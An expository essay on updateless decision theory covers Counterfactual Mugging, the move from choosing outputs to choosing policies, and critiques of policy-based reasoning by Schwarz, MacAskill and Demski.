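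If Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of S, the agent arguably does observe heads in the tails world. An updating agent who thought she might be that copy could not rule out tails, and might pay after all. But Omega may be able to work out what S would return by studying its code, without running it. Then nobody observes heads in the tails world, yet the balance there still depends on the agent's output. AlephNeil argues that it should not matter whether Omega runs a copy, because a predictor that always matches the agent's choice is equivalent, for the purposes of choosing, to the agent making that choice a second time with the same information.

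Nesov deliberately excluded more ordinary reasons for paying. The deal happens only once, so the agent cannot gain a reputation for paying. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches, so almost none contain a version of the agent that collects the prize. The agent hears about the deal only after the toss, so it could not bind itself beforehand, for example by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused. People disagree about whether paying is rational under these conditions, but the formula recommends it.

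Dynamic consistency conflicts here with the principle that preferences after an observation should ignore past actions, forgone payoffs and events that did not happen. Economists such as Spyros Galanis call this principle consequentialism, a word philosophers use for a different idea in ethics. According to Hanany and Klibanoff, dynamic consistency is the main justification for Bayesian updating under expected utility. *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato, 2002) formally proves how dynamic consistency, consequentialism and Bayesian updating are related. In Savage's framework, what an act yields in one state does not depend on what the agent would have done in another, so an agent can satisfy both principles by updating. In Counterfactual Mugging, it has to give one of them up. An agent following UDT sticks to the plan that was best before the toss, and so lets an event that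 did not happen affect its choice.

### How much the prediction has to depend on the choice

Omega need not be a perfect predictor. Dai notes that the agent has to estimate how much paying raises the probability that Omega predicts "pay". Let a be the probability of that prediction if S returns "pay" on heads, and b the probability if S returns "refuse". Paying scores 50 + 5,000 × a, and refusing scores 100 + 5,000 × b, so the agent pays if a − b is greater than 0.01. A predictor that was right 51% of the time, whether the agent would pay or refuse, would be accurate enough.

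If Omega only guesses, then a equals b. The tails world again adds the same amount to both scores, and the second condition holds, so UDT and updating both imply that the agent should keep its $100.

The second condition can also fail because the agent's output affects whether it receives the input. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver finds the agent stranded in the desert and offers a lift only if he predicts that the agent will pay him on reaching town. AlephNeil assigns a utility of 0 to being left in the desert and 10 to being rescued, with 1 subtracted for paying. Once in town, an updating agent compares 9 for paying with 10 for refusing, and refuses. But if the driver predicts correctly, an agent that would refuse never gets to town. Under UDT, the output "pay" therefore scores 9 and "refuse" scores 0, so the agent pays.

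UDT does not always recommend paying. *UDT1.01* describes a problem called XOR Blackmail, in which a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $10,000 to treat. Omega sends the owner a letter only if either the house has termites or the owner will respond by sending $100, but not both. An owner who updates on the letter and follows EDT pays, because paying would be evidence that the house has no termites. But paying does not prevent termites, and an owner who would pay receives the letter 99% of the time, so her expected loss is $199. An owner who would refuse has an expected loss of $100, so UDT recommends refusing.

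Since worlds in which the agent does not observe X can affect its choice, the agent has to consider every world whose outcome depends on S(X). A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a being called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent's prior gives a weight of p to a world with No-mega and 1 − p to Omega and its coin. With Nesov's amounts, paying gains $4,950 × (1 − p) on average and refusing gains $10,000 × p, so the agent should pay only if p is less than about 0.33.

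One reply in the comments is that Omega has actually appeared and No-mega has not. An updating agent could accept this, but an agent following UDT cannot use it to lower the weight of the No-mega world. Other commenters argue, in a reply the UDT agent can use, that a world with No-mega deserves much less weight from the start, and that one could just as easily imagine a third being who rewards people for paying. If they are right about the prior, the agent should still pay Omega.

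## Choosing one policy for all possible observations

In each of the problems above, the agent can find its best output for one input without knowing its outputs for the others. In Counterfactual Mugging, only its answer to heads matters. But some payoffs depend on several of the agent's answers together, and in February 2010 Dai reported that UDT1 can get these cases wrong. His fix, UDT1.1, has the agent choose a policy, a function that gives an output for every possible input.

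### The coordination fault

LessWrong's entry on UDT gives an example of the fault. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent how it landed, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. She also simulates the agent to find out what it would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. If the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing.

| S on "heads" | S on "tails" | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails |
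|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| $20 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |

Each row has the same payoff on both sides of the coin, so the odds of the toss make no difference.

Suppose the coin lands heads. To score its two options, a UDT1 agent needs an estimate of what S returns on "tails". Let q be the probability that its mathematical intuition M gives to $10 there, and suppose that q is the same whichever option the agent is considering. Then:

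EU_heads($10) = q × 10 + (1 − q) × 0 = 10q

EU_heads($20) = q × 0 + (1 − q) × 20 = 20(1 − q)

The score for $10 is higher if q is greater than 2/3. With q at 0.9, for example, $10 scores 9 and $20 scores 2, so the agent picks $10. If it has the same expectation about its counterpart when the coin lands tails, it picks $10 then too. It therefore always gets $10, although an agent with q below 2/3 would always get $20.

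The agent is also right to expect that its counterpart will pick $10, and given that, picking $20 would earn it nothing. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. If both picked $20, that would also be an equilibrium, and both would get more. The two players can end up in the worse equilibrium even though they have the same code and the same preferences.

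UDT1 already takes account of logical links between the agent's outputs. Arguably, the agent should therefore expect its two answers to match, since the same program produces both and the two sides of the coin play the same role. This would help if the agent believed it strongly enough. Suppose M gives probability r to a link that makes the answers match, and otherwise treats the counterpart's answer as independent, with probability q of being $10. The $10 option then scores 10 × [r + (1 − r) × q], and the $20 option scores 20 × [r + (1 − r) × (1 − q)]. If r is greater than 1/2, the $20 option scores higher whatever q is.

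But UDT1 does not supply such an r, because "heads" and "tails" are different inputs and a program can return different outputs on them. In Slepnev's proof-searching model, the agent would look for a proof that returning $20 on "heads" leads to some particular payoff. The payoff also depends on what S returns on "tails", so unless the agent can prove something about that output too, it has no proof on which to base its choice.

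Expecting the answers to match does not help in Dai's own example either. Omega copies the agent, tells one copy that its number is 1 and the other that its number is 2, and asks each to choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. If copy 1 expects its counterpart to make the same choice, A and B both yield $0. If it expects the counterpart to do the opposite, A and B both yield $10. Either way the options tie, so the agent needs a rule for ties, such as picking A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and follows the same rule, so both copies pick A and get nothing.

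Dai had described a related difficulty in *SSA and game theory* (2002). (SSA is the self-sampling assumption, a rule for reasoning about which of several observers one is.) Two copies of a person must each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. If both choose 1, the person wins a television and a stereo. If both choose 2, the person wins two televisions, one of them inferior, which the person considers a worse result. Dai noted that both choosing 2 may still be an equilibrium, and that the copies can avoid it by coordinating beforehand or implicitly. UDT1 solves this problem because the copies have the same input, so one output of S determines both choices. In the coin problem the inputs differ, so the worse equilibrium becomes possible again.

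### From outputs to policies

When a UDT1.1 agent receives an input, it first works out which policy has the highest expected utility under its prior, without using the input. It then looks up what that policy returns on the input. In McAllister's formulation, building such an agent also requires a set of policies that S might be implementing, for all S knows. The mathematical intuition now takes a policy f and a vector of execution histories E, and returns the probability that the programs would have those histories if S implemented f.

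| | UDT1 | UDT1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent compares | Outputs Y for the input X it received | Policies f, which cover every input |
| Score | EU_X(Y) = the sum, over all vectors E, of M(X, Y, E) × U(E) | EU(f) = the sum, over all vectors E, of M(f, E) × U(E) |
| What it returns on X | The Y with the highest EU_X(Y) | f\*(X), where f\* is the policy with the highest EU(f) |

X does not appear in the UDT1.1 score, so the agent could do the whole calculation before observing anything. McAllister points out that an agent that remembers f\* never needs to calculate another expected utility.

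The coin problem has four policies, one for each row of the payoff table, with scores of 10, 0, 0 and 20. Each policy specifies both answers, so M no longer has to estimate what the counterpart would do. The agent finds that f\* returns $20 on either side, so it always picks $20.

The numbered copies also have four policies to compare. Two of them, "A if 1, B if 2" and "B if 1, A if 2", tie as winners. The tie no longer causes a problem because both copies do the same calculation with no input, so a fixed tie-breaking rule leads them to the same policy. Each copy then looks up the entry for its own number.

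Dai offered this repair for agents that share their code and preferences. Two agents with different code might list the policies in different orders and settle on different winning policies, so they could both pick A again. Agents with different preferences might not even agree on which policies win.

### When a policy does better than updating

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that choosing a policy is never worse than updating and then choosing an act. "Update on whatever you see, then take the best act" is itself a policy. An agent that compares all policies can adopt this one when it is best, and otherwise can adopt a better policy that is unavailable to an agent that always updates. They conclude that where the two methods disagree, the agent that chooses a policy does better.

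Their conclusion holds only if "better" means a higher expected utility under the prior, since the best policy can leave the agent worse off in the world it turns out to be in. The payoffs must also depend only on which policy the agent has. If somebody fined agents for comparing policies, an agent that updated might do better.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the advantage with an artificial agent that trades stocks. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code has written a virus that would cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once he deploys it, the agent can stop it by sending him $100 million within a day. He will deploy the virus only if he is sure that the agent will pay. An agent that follows CDT will pay once the virus is deployed, because it prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus.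 If the agent's policy is to refuse, he never deploys it and the agent loses nothing.

In that example the agent never has to carry out its refusal, but in a case from LessWrong's entry, the agent might have to carry out a threat. Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, carrying out the threat only adds to her losses, and standard game theory rules out plans that depend on her doing so. Under UDT, it can be rational for Alice to be someone who follows through if Bob rarely steals from such people. Suppose that she loses 10 from a theft and another 30 from following through. If Bob steals half the time from an Alice who would let it go, she loses 5 on average. If he steals with probability s from an Alice who would follow through, she loses 40 × s on average, so the threat is worth keeping if s is less than 1/8.

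UDT1 can reach the same answers in both cases, because in each case only one entry of the policy is in question. Those answers depend on the agent not updating. UDT1.1 differs from UDT1 only if the value of one entry depends on another entry.

Choosing among policies also requires a way to determine what follows from each policy. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of the blackmail in which the researcher predicts the agent's behavior from its original source code, and the agent can modify itself after he has obtained that code. A version of CDT that chose among policies would still pay, because it would treat the prediction as causally independent of anything the agent did later. UDT recommends refusing because it also counts the logical consequences of the agent's output. Philosophers had proposed choosing among policies before Dai did. Soares and Fallenstein cite David Gauthier's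 1994 work and a 2004 paper in which Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne applied the idea to an infinite decision problem.

### Learning without changing the prior

In the urn example, the agent learned from each ball without changing its prior. An agent that fixes its whole policy in advance can do the same, because a policy can give different outputs for different evidence. A doctor going on holiday might leave instructions to treat a patient if a test comes back positive and to send the patient home if it comes back negative. She doesn't know the result when she writes the instructions, but the patient's treatment still depends on it.

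Suppose a coin is biased, so that it lands on one side 80% of the time, and the agent's prior gives equal weight to a bias towards heads and a bias towards tails. The agent sees one toss and then bets on the next, gaining 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It has four policies:

| Policy | Score if biased to heads | Score if biased to tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet on heads | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
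| Always bet on tails | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Bet on the side it saw | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Bet on the other side | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The third policy wins a bet when the two tosses match, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A UDT1.1 agent adopts this policy before the first toss. If the agent then sees heads, it bets on heads, and the weights in its calculation remain 0.5 and 0.5. An agent that updated would raise its credence in a bias towards heads to 0.8 and would also bet on heads.

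Choosing one policy for all possible observations is different from ignoring evidence. An agent that ignored the first toss could use only the first two policies, and would win half its bets. The UDT1.1 agent also considers those policies, but rejects them because they score lower than a policy that uses the evidence.

With more tosses, the agent can do better still. Since the input X includes the agent's memories, after three tosses it is a record of all three and not just the latest. The best policy is then to bet on whichever side came up more often, and it wins about 74% of the time. What the agent does late in its life can depend in this way on everything it has seen, while its prior stays the same throughout. (If its memory fails and it receives the same input at two different times, its policy has to treat both times alike.)

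### The cost of comparing every policy

The number of policies grows extremely fast. After n yes-or-no observations, there are 2^n histories that the agent might have seen. A policy for a single yes-or-no decision assigns one of two answers to each history, so there are 2^(2^n) policies. For the bet on the biased coin, the figures are:

| Tosses seen before the bet | Possible histories | Policies | Expected utility of the best policy |
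|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 0.765 |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 1.8 × 10^308 | 0.788 |

These figures are for one decision. If the agent also bets before each of the five tosses, its policy has to cover 63 histories, and there are about 9 × 10^18 possible policies.

UDT1.1 is therefore more useful as a definition of the best choice than as a way of finding it. Soares and Fallenstein defend studying procedures that nobody could run. They argue that someone who cannot state what the best decision is in theory is probably not ready to design shortcuts for finding it in practice.

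With the biased coin, a bet made after one history doesn't affect what the agent wins after another, so a policy's expected utility is a sum with one term for each history. The agent can therefore choose the best bet for each history separately, without comparing whole policies. After five tosses there are 32 possible histories, so this takes 32 comparisons between two bets. The agent can also wait to see which history occurs and work out the best bet only for that one, as a UDT1 agent does.

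This shortcut fails when the answers interact. In the worst case, the agent might receive a reward only if all 32 of its answers matched one particular list. Unless the agent could work out the list from the world program, trying other policies would give it no clue about which one to adopt.

Improving a policy one entry at a time takes less computation than comparing every policy, but it can reproduce the problem Dai set out to fix. Suppose an agent choosing between $10 and $20 starts with the policy of always picking $10. Changing its answer for heads alone lowers the score from 10 to 0, and so does changing its answer for tails alone. The search therefore stops at a policy worth half as much as the best one. To avoid this, the agent needs to know enough about how its answers interact to change the right ones together.

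## Arguments for and against counting worlds known not to be actual

An agent that follows UDT pays Omega $100 for the sake of a coin-toss outcome that it knows did not happen. Paying follows from the formula, but someone who doubts the formula needs a reason to count a world that the agent has ruled out.

### The planning argument

The usual reason begins with what the agent would have wanted before it saw anything. In Counterfactual Mugging, the argument goes like this:

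1. Under the prior, the policy of paying on heads is better than the policy of refusing.
2. Seeing heads changes nothing by which the agent ranked the two policies.
3. A rational agent follows the best policy unless something by which it ranked the policies has changed.
4. Therefore a rational agent that sees heads pays.

Premise 1 follows by arithmetic from the prior and the story about Omega, but it doesn't imply that the agent ever made a plan. In Nesov's version, the agent first hears of the deal after the toss, so it never actually made the ranking, though it could have. This weakens premise 3, because the agent has no resolution to break. Part of the appeal of sticking to plans comes from cases where someone does break a resolution, such as a person who lets herself down by resolving to get up at six and then staying in bed.

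Premise 2 is true of the agent's desires, since the agent wants money as much as it did before. But the ranking also depended on the weights of the two worlds. If those weights are credences, seeing heads lowers the weight of the tails world from 0.5 to 0, and the premise is false. In Dai's formalism the weights are part of the utility function, which observations do not affect, so the premise is true. A defender of updating can therefore consistently reject premise 2 by holding that the weights are credences.

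Someone who finds premise 3 too strong has to argue that learning the coin landed heads changes what the agent should aim at, from a good average over heads and tails to a good result on heads. People are often right to drop a plan when they learn something new, but this alone doesn't refute the premise. A policy already specifies an action for every observation, and the agent took the action for heads into account when it ranked the paying policy.

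Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, uses a test that bears on premise 3. Following Skyrms, he calls a decision rule self-recommending if it ranks the strategy its followers will carry out among the best available. He doesn't count every failure against a rule, since an agent may expect to forget what she knows or to want different things later. An alcoholic may rank "go to the bar and don't drink" highest and still do well to stay at home, because she expects to drink. But CDT and EDT can both fail the test even when the agent expects to update correctly, keep her desires and obey the rule. Meacham considers this a reason to look for another rule, though not a conclusive one.

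### Binding oneself, and the forerunners of UDT

Meacham illustrates how CDT fails with Satan's Apple, a case from the 2004 paper by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its fraction of the apple, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. One piece cannot make the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she gains by accepting each piece, whatever she does about the rest. She therefore accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Eve foresees this outcome, and the case involves no predictor.

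Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne attribute Eve's trouble to her inability to bind herself, not to decision theory. If she could irrevocably bind herself to stop after some number of pieces, CDT would allow her to do so. Meacham replies that a problem in which she can bind herself is a different problem. Omniscience would help Eve too, he argues, but that does not excuse a rule that gives bad advice to people who are not omniscient. He grants that a rule would not be at fault if no rule could avoid the disaster without binding, but he constructs one that can, which he calls cohesive decision theory.

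The rule tells the agent to do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do. A comprehensive strategy s gives an act for every decision problem that the agent might face, and its score is:

CoEU(s) = the sum, over all worlds w, of ic(w : s) × iu(w)

Here iu is the agent's initial utility function, and ic(w : s) is her initial credence in world w on the supposition that she follows strategy s. The theory has two versions, depending on whether that supposition is read causally or evidentially. Both score strategies by her initial credences and utilities, not her current credences, although the best strategy may prescribe different acts for different current credences.

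Meacham's rule resembles older proposals by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, whose "resolute" agent carries out her plan even when the next step has become unattractive. The older theories require a prior plan or commitment, whereas cohesive decision theory requires no plan, foresight or willpower, so it also applies to someone who first hears of Omega after the toss.

Dai says that Meacham's theory lacks the logical and algorithmic side of UDT and is closer to an updateless version of EDT or CDT. If the predictor in Newcomb's original problem made its forecast before the agent was born, the causal version of Meacham's theory takes both boxes, for the same reason that a CDT agent choosing among policies would still pay the researcher with the virus. The evidential version takes one box, as UDT does, but only because the agent's strategy is evidence about the forecast.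 It does not distinguish, as Dai does, between calculations that must match the agent's and those that merely tend to.

An obvious complaint is that an agent should do what is reasonable by her current credences, not her initial ones. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, the complaint assumes that the standard theory is right. He thinks we should accept whichever theory gives the intuitively correct prescriptions. Judging theories this way protects his own from a quick refutation, but it also lets opponents cite cases in which following the best policy looks terrible.

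### Seeing what is in the boxes

In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. An agent that takes one box whatever it sees still does far better on average than one that always takes both, and the averages are the same as in the original problem. But here EDT agrees with CDT that the agent should take both boxes. The agent can already see the contents, so its choice is no longer evidence about them, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether or not the million is there.

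The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), considers it obvious that the agent should take the extra $1,000. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT), which agrees with UDT about this case, and he says the theory makes "insane recommendations". In his plainest example, a blackmailer can ruin you by revealing a secret but will keep quiet if you pay $1 once, and you know you will never face such a choice again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz answers that you *are* being blackmailed, and that avoiding it is not one of your options. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

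William MacAskill presents a higher-stakes case, called Bomb, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free but contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. Under CDT and EDT, you should take Right. MacAskill says that under FDT, you should take Left.

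Whether UDT agrees depends on a detail that a comment under MacAskill's critique raises: what did the simulated person see? If she saw no bomb, you can have the policy of taking Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The predictor will then almost always leave Left empty for you, and if she errs, you lose only $100. UDT recommends this policy, so it tells you to take Right. To make trouble for UDT, the simulated person must see what you see, including the bomb. Your answer to that sight then has these results:

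| Choice on seeing a bomb in Left | Predictor right | Predictor wrong (1 in 10^24) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left is empty; you take it and pay nothing | Left has a bomb; you burn to death |
| Right | Left has a bomb; you pay $100 | Left is empty; you take it and pay nothing |

Suppose that burning to death is as bad for you as losing D dollars. Left costs D / 10^24 dollars on average and Right costs almost exactly $100, so UDT recommends Left if D is less than about 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion). People accept far greater risks of death to save $100, for instance by driving across town to a cheaper shop, so Left is not a strange choice when judged in advance. It looks strange because the story puts you in the one case in a trillion trillion where it kills you.

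MacAskill turns the intuition into a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state it is in and what each act would yield, it should choose the act that yields the most. He considers this among the most basic constraints on any decision theory. He adds that a similar principle would cover near-certainty, in reply to Bayesians who might object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. Beyond Bomb, the principle also forbids paying Omega after the coin lands heads, and paying the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker once you are in town. Anyone who accepts it must accept that rational people whom the driver can predict will die in the desert.

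Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, replied under MacAskill's post that UDT's standard of success is expected utility under the prior, and that Left is the best choice under the probabilities that define the problem. He proposed that every decision problem should clearly specify how agents are put into it. Bomb includes a predictor with a known error rate, so, he argued, it implies a range of cases, and we should judge an agent by how it does across that range. MacAskill does not find this standard compelling. He imagines someone whose prior favoured avocado sandwiches but who has since learned that she prefers hummus. Judged by the prior, he says, she should choose avocado. Demski answers that the best policy under the prior is to eat whichever one you turn out to like, which now means hummus.

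In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use a variant of Counterfactual Mugging to show when UDT responds to evidence as an updating agent would. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and the agent starts out treating all biases as equally likely. After the agent watches some practice tosses, Omega tosses the coin again. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should use those tosses to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead gives the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what it saw. UDT uses the practice tosses when Omega's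 prediction takes them into account, and ignores them when it doesn't.

### What it means for an agent to do better

Yudkowsky and Soares support FDT by pointing out that its followers end up with more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on how we measure success. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better, and those who refuse come out ahead only if we also count how rarely they are blackmailed. An engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its lifetime would count that, but even she would avoid FDT in a world where somebody punished its followers. Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. CDT generally does better by that test, though he concedes that he cannot prove it is the right one.

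The two measures diverge further in his Procreation case. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. The man prefers a miserable life to not existing, and if FDT recommended childlessness, he would probably never have been born. FDT therefore recommends having children. Schwarz points out that FDT agents in this situation have much worse lives than CDT agents, but this comparison includes only people who exist. If we apply the man's preferences without assuming that he exists, the policy of having children may be better because it makes his existence more likely. The case doesn't settle whether a person who knows that he exists should still give weight to the possibility that he might not have existed.

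MacAskill thinks the two sides are partly answering different questions. Ethicists distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, from a decision procedure, which people follow in practice. A utilitarian may hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and still advise people to keep promises without calculating. MacAskill suggests applying CDT separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else we might evaluate, a view he calls global CDT. Global CDT can imply that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act and that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Like the followers of CDT who would cultivate a disposition to one-box, he sees no contradiction in a rational disposition that sometimes produces an irrational act.

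Schwarz offers another way to get the benefits, which is to change what the agent values and leave the theory of rational choice alone. If Donald, his blackmail victim, is so proud that he would rather be ruined than submit, then refusing is rational under CDT. If two twins in a prisoner's dilemma each care as much about the other as about themselves, then staying silent is rational for both. People may have evolved such motives. The method works for cases that come up often, but such an agent still takes both of Newcomb's boxes.

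Global CDT also fails to reproduce all of UDT's recommendations. It evaluates dispositions by their causal effects, using the agent's current credences. Someone who first hears of Omega after seeing heads expects to gain nothing from being disposed to pay. Global CDT explains why she might have been glad to have that disposition earlier, but it gives her no reason to acquire it now. The planning argument was supposed to show that she should pay anyway.

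### Putting an agent into a decision problem

In February 2026 Demski argued against treating acts and policies as separate subjects. He thinks philosophers describe decision problems too narrowly, usually by specifying what an agent believes and wants at one moment and which acts are open to it. Demski calls this a decision-point, and he calls a function from decision-points to acts a decision procedure. He defines a decision problem as a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a world and a utility, possibly with some randomness. While the problem runs, it can call the procedure on several decision-points, as Omega does to find out what the agent would do on heads, but it cannot read the procedure's source code. Dai's world programs, which call S and produce a history, have much the same structure.

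This definition lets us check whether the agent's beliefs would be true of the problem. Demski calls a problem observation-calibrated for a procedure if, roughly, the beliefs the problem supplies with each observation match the statistics of the worlds it produces when that procedure makes the choices. He considers it unfair to criticise a procedure for choosing badly based on false information.

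In one version of Transparent Newcomb, Omega fills the large box if the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that box empty. We can put any decision procedure into this problem by calling it on "the large box is empty", filling the box accordingly, and then calling it on what is really there. If Omega never errs, an agent that would leave the $1,000 never sees an empty box. CDT and EDT would take the $1,000, so they do see one. One reader's intuition was that the story makes no sense if an agent can contradict a perfect predictor. Demski's definition handles this by letting Omega call the procedure on an observation that never occurs in the resulting world.

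The smoking lesion problem fails the check for CDT. Suppose one person in five has the lesion and everyone follows CDT. Everyone then smokes, so one smoker in five has the lesion, the same proportion as in the whole population. Smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion, and an agent that knows it follows CDT cannot believe both that the problem's statistics are true and that they apply to itself. Demski concludes that we cannot put CDT into this problem as described. He usually counts this in a procedure's favour, since the procedure can't make a mistake in a situation that never arises, but he allows that it will sometimes count against the procedure.

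David Lewis rejected requirements like calibration because he wanted decision theory to advise people who are somewhat irrational and who may be wrong about themselves. Demski accepts that real agents make such mistakes, but he would drop calibration only in exchange for a theory of how agents learn about their own behaviour.

If we judge procedures by their average utility over an observation-calibrated problem, UDT is optimal, meaning that no procedure beats the one it defines for that problem. This follows almost directly from the standard, because averaging over the whole problem is the same as scoring policies by the problem's prior. A defender of CDT who wants the best act at each decision-point can reject that standard. Demski also describes a stricter condition, subjective-state calibration, which favours updating. It requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate at every call, so Omega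 may imagine only agents who know that they might be imaginary. He prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, but admits that the two conditions may be equally general.

He also concedes that UDT does not define one procedure that is best for every problem, because the procedure has to supply a prior that the problem does not provide. CDT and EDT need only the decision-point (which, for CDT, includes causal information). Suppose that in one version of Counterfactual Mugging the coin is fair, while in another it had only one chance in a thousand of landing tails. With $100 at stake on heads and $10,000 on tails, paying is better if the chance of tails was above 1/101, so the agent should pay in the first version and refuse in the second. But once it has seen heads and updated, it is certain of heads in both, and if it keeps no record of the earlier odds, it has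 the same decision-point. No rule that uses only the decision-point can give the right answer to both. An agent could keep its prior alongside its current beliefs, but somebody still has to specify what that prior should be.

Demski doesn't separate acts from policies because he sees an agent as a collection of decisions that share a purpose, and he thinks good advice should not set them against one another. Yet he doesn't conclude that every agent must pay Omega. An agent that is uncertain what it should care about might treat how the coin actually landed as part of the answer. It could then treat its heads and tails versions as parties with different interests, and accept any policy that can't be improved for one without making the other worse off. Refusing to pay would meet that condition, because paying makes the heads version worse off. If every fact bears on what the agent should care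 about, it behaves like an agent that updates, and if none does, it follows ordinary UDT. Demski says he has not worked out the details.

### Agents that would keep their own rule

Another argument for UDT is that an agent following it does not want to replace it, unlike a CDT agent that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor. Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with them is not motivated to change them. They present their results as mathematical sketches, and eventually want to show that AI systems would preserve their own safety properties.

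UDT1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy if utility depends only on a policy's effective behaviour, an assumption the paper calls Policy Fairness. For any policy that includes self-modifying acts, there is another that replaces each of those acts with one that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged, and that prescribes whatever behaviour the modification would have forced. The two policies have the same effective behaviour, so under Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility. UDT1.1 may therefore be indifferent between modifying itself and not. Without some assumption of fairness the result would fail, because agents could receive less utility for not modifying themselves.

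Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because UDT1.1 chooses the whole policy at once and never has to trust a later decision that it can't foresee. They turn instead to UDT1, which chooses one output at a time. Their first theorem for UDT1 adds an assumption called Policy Coordination: if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's outputs must also look at least as good when the agent considers it alone. This rules out cases like the coin problem, where UDT1 can settle for $10 when $20 is available. They admit that the agent then trusts itself mainly because the theorem assumes it never settles for a worse policy in this way.

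A further theorem has the agent reason about its own rule without knowing which acts the rule will select. It needs five assumptions:

- A self-modifying act changes the response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force another self-modification.
- Making the change is worth the same as pretending to make it and having the new response already.
- The agent expects a choice selected as the best to be worth at least as much as the best choice it can identify now.
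- The agent is certain that what looks best for one observation alone is also best in combination with its best response to another.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT1.

Given all five assumptions, UDT1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying act. The paper compares the third assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also requires an agent that can assign probabilities to its own expectations, which is hard to do without contradiction.

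These theorems support the claim that UDT has an advantage over CDT if a rational agent should be content with its own decision rule. They do not show that contentment makes a rule correct. The agent ranks its possible modifications by the same prior it uses for everything else, so the theorem would also hold for UDT1.1 with an absurd prior.

### Updating as indifference

Benja Fallenstein, who once argued against paying in some versions of Counterfactual Mugging but later changed position, considered a way to describe updating in updateless terms: the agent is indifferent to what happens in worlds where nobody has its present experience, rather than treating those worlds as impossible. It still scores policies under the prior, but sets the utility of every such world to zero.

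In Counterfactual Mugging, suppose Omega predicts without running a copy of the agent, so nobody sees heads in the tails world. That world then adds 0 to the score of either choice. Paying gets a score of 0.5 × 0 = 0 and refusing gets 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the agent refuses, as an ordinary updating agent does. The two methods agree whenever the agent's policy does not affect the total probability that it has the experience, because updating then only divides every score by the same number.

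Fallenstein rejects this reading because of a case in which an agent's policy affects which world it has the experience in. Omega wakes you in the year 2100 and hands you a button that does nothing except hurt you. It gives you the button only if humanity has flourished and it predicted that you would press, or if humanity has died out and it predicted that you would not. Suppose survival and extinction are equally likely, survival is worth 1,000, extinction is worth 0, pressing subtracts 1, and Omega predicts wrongly 1% of the time.

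| Method | Score for pressing | Score for not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| UDT | 499.5 | 500 |
| Updating on having the button, given each policy | 989 | 10 |
| Indifference to worlds where you lack the button | 494.5 | 5 |

UDT recommends not pressing the button, because pressing hurts you and does nothing for humanity. The other two methods recommend pressing, as though you could save humanity by arranging to receive the button in a world where humanity had survived. The problem comes from combining updating with the evidential question of what your policy indicates about the world. Updating alone doesn't cause it, since an agent that updates and then follows CDT won't press either, because pressing has no good causal effects.

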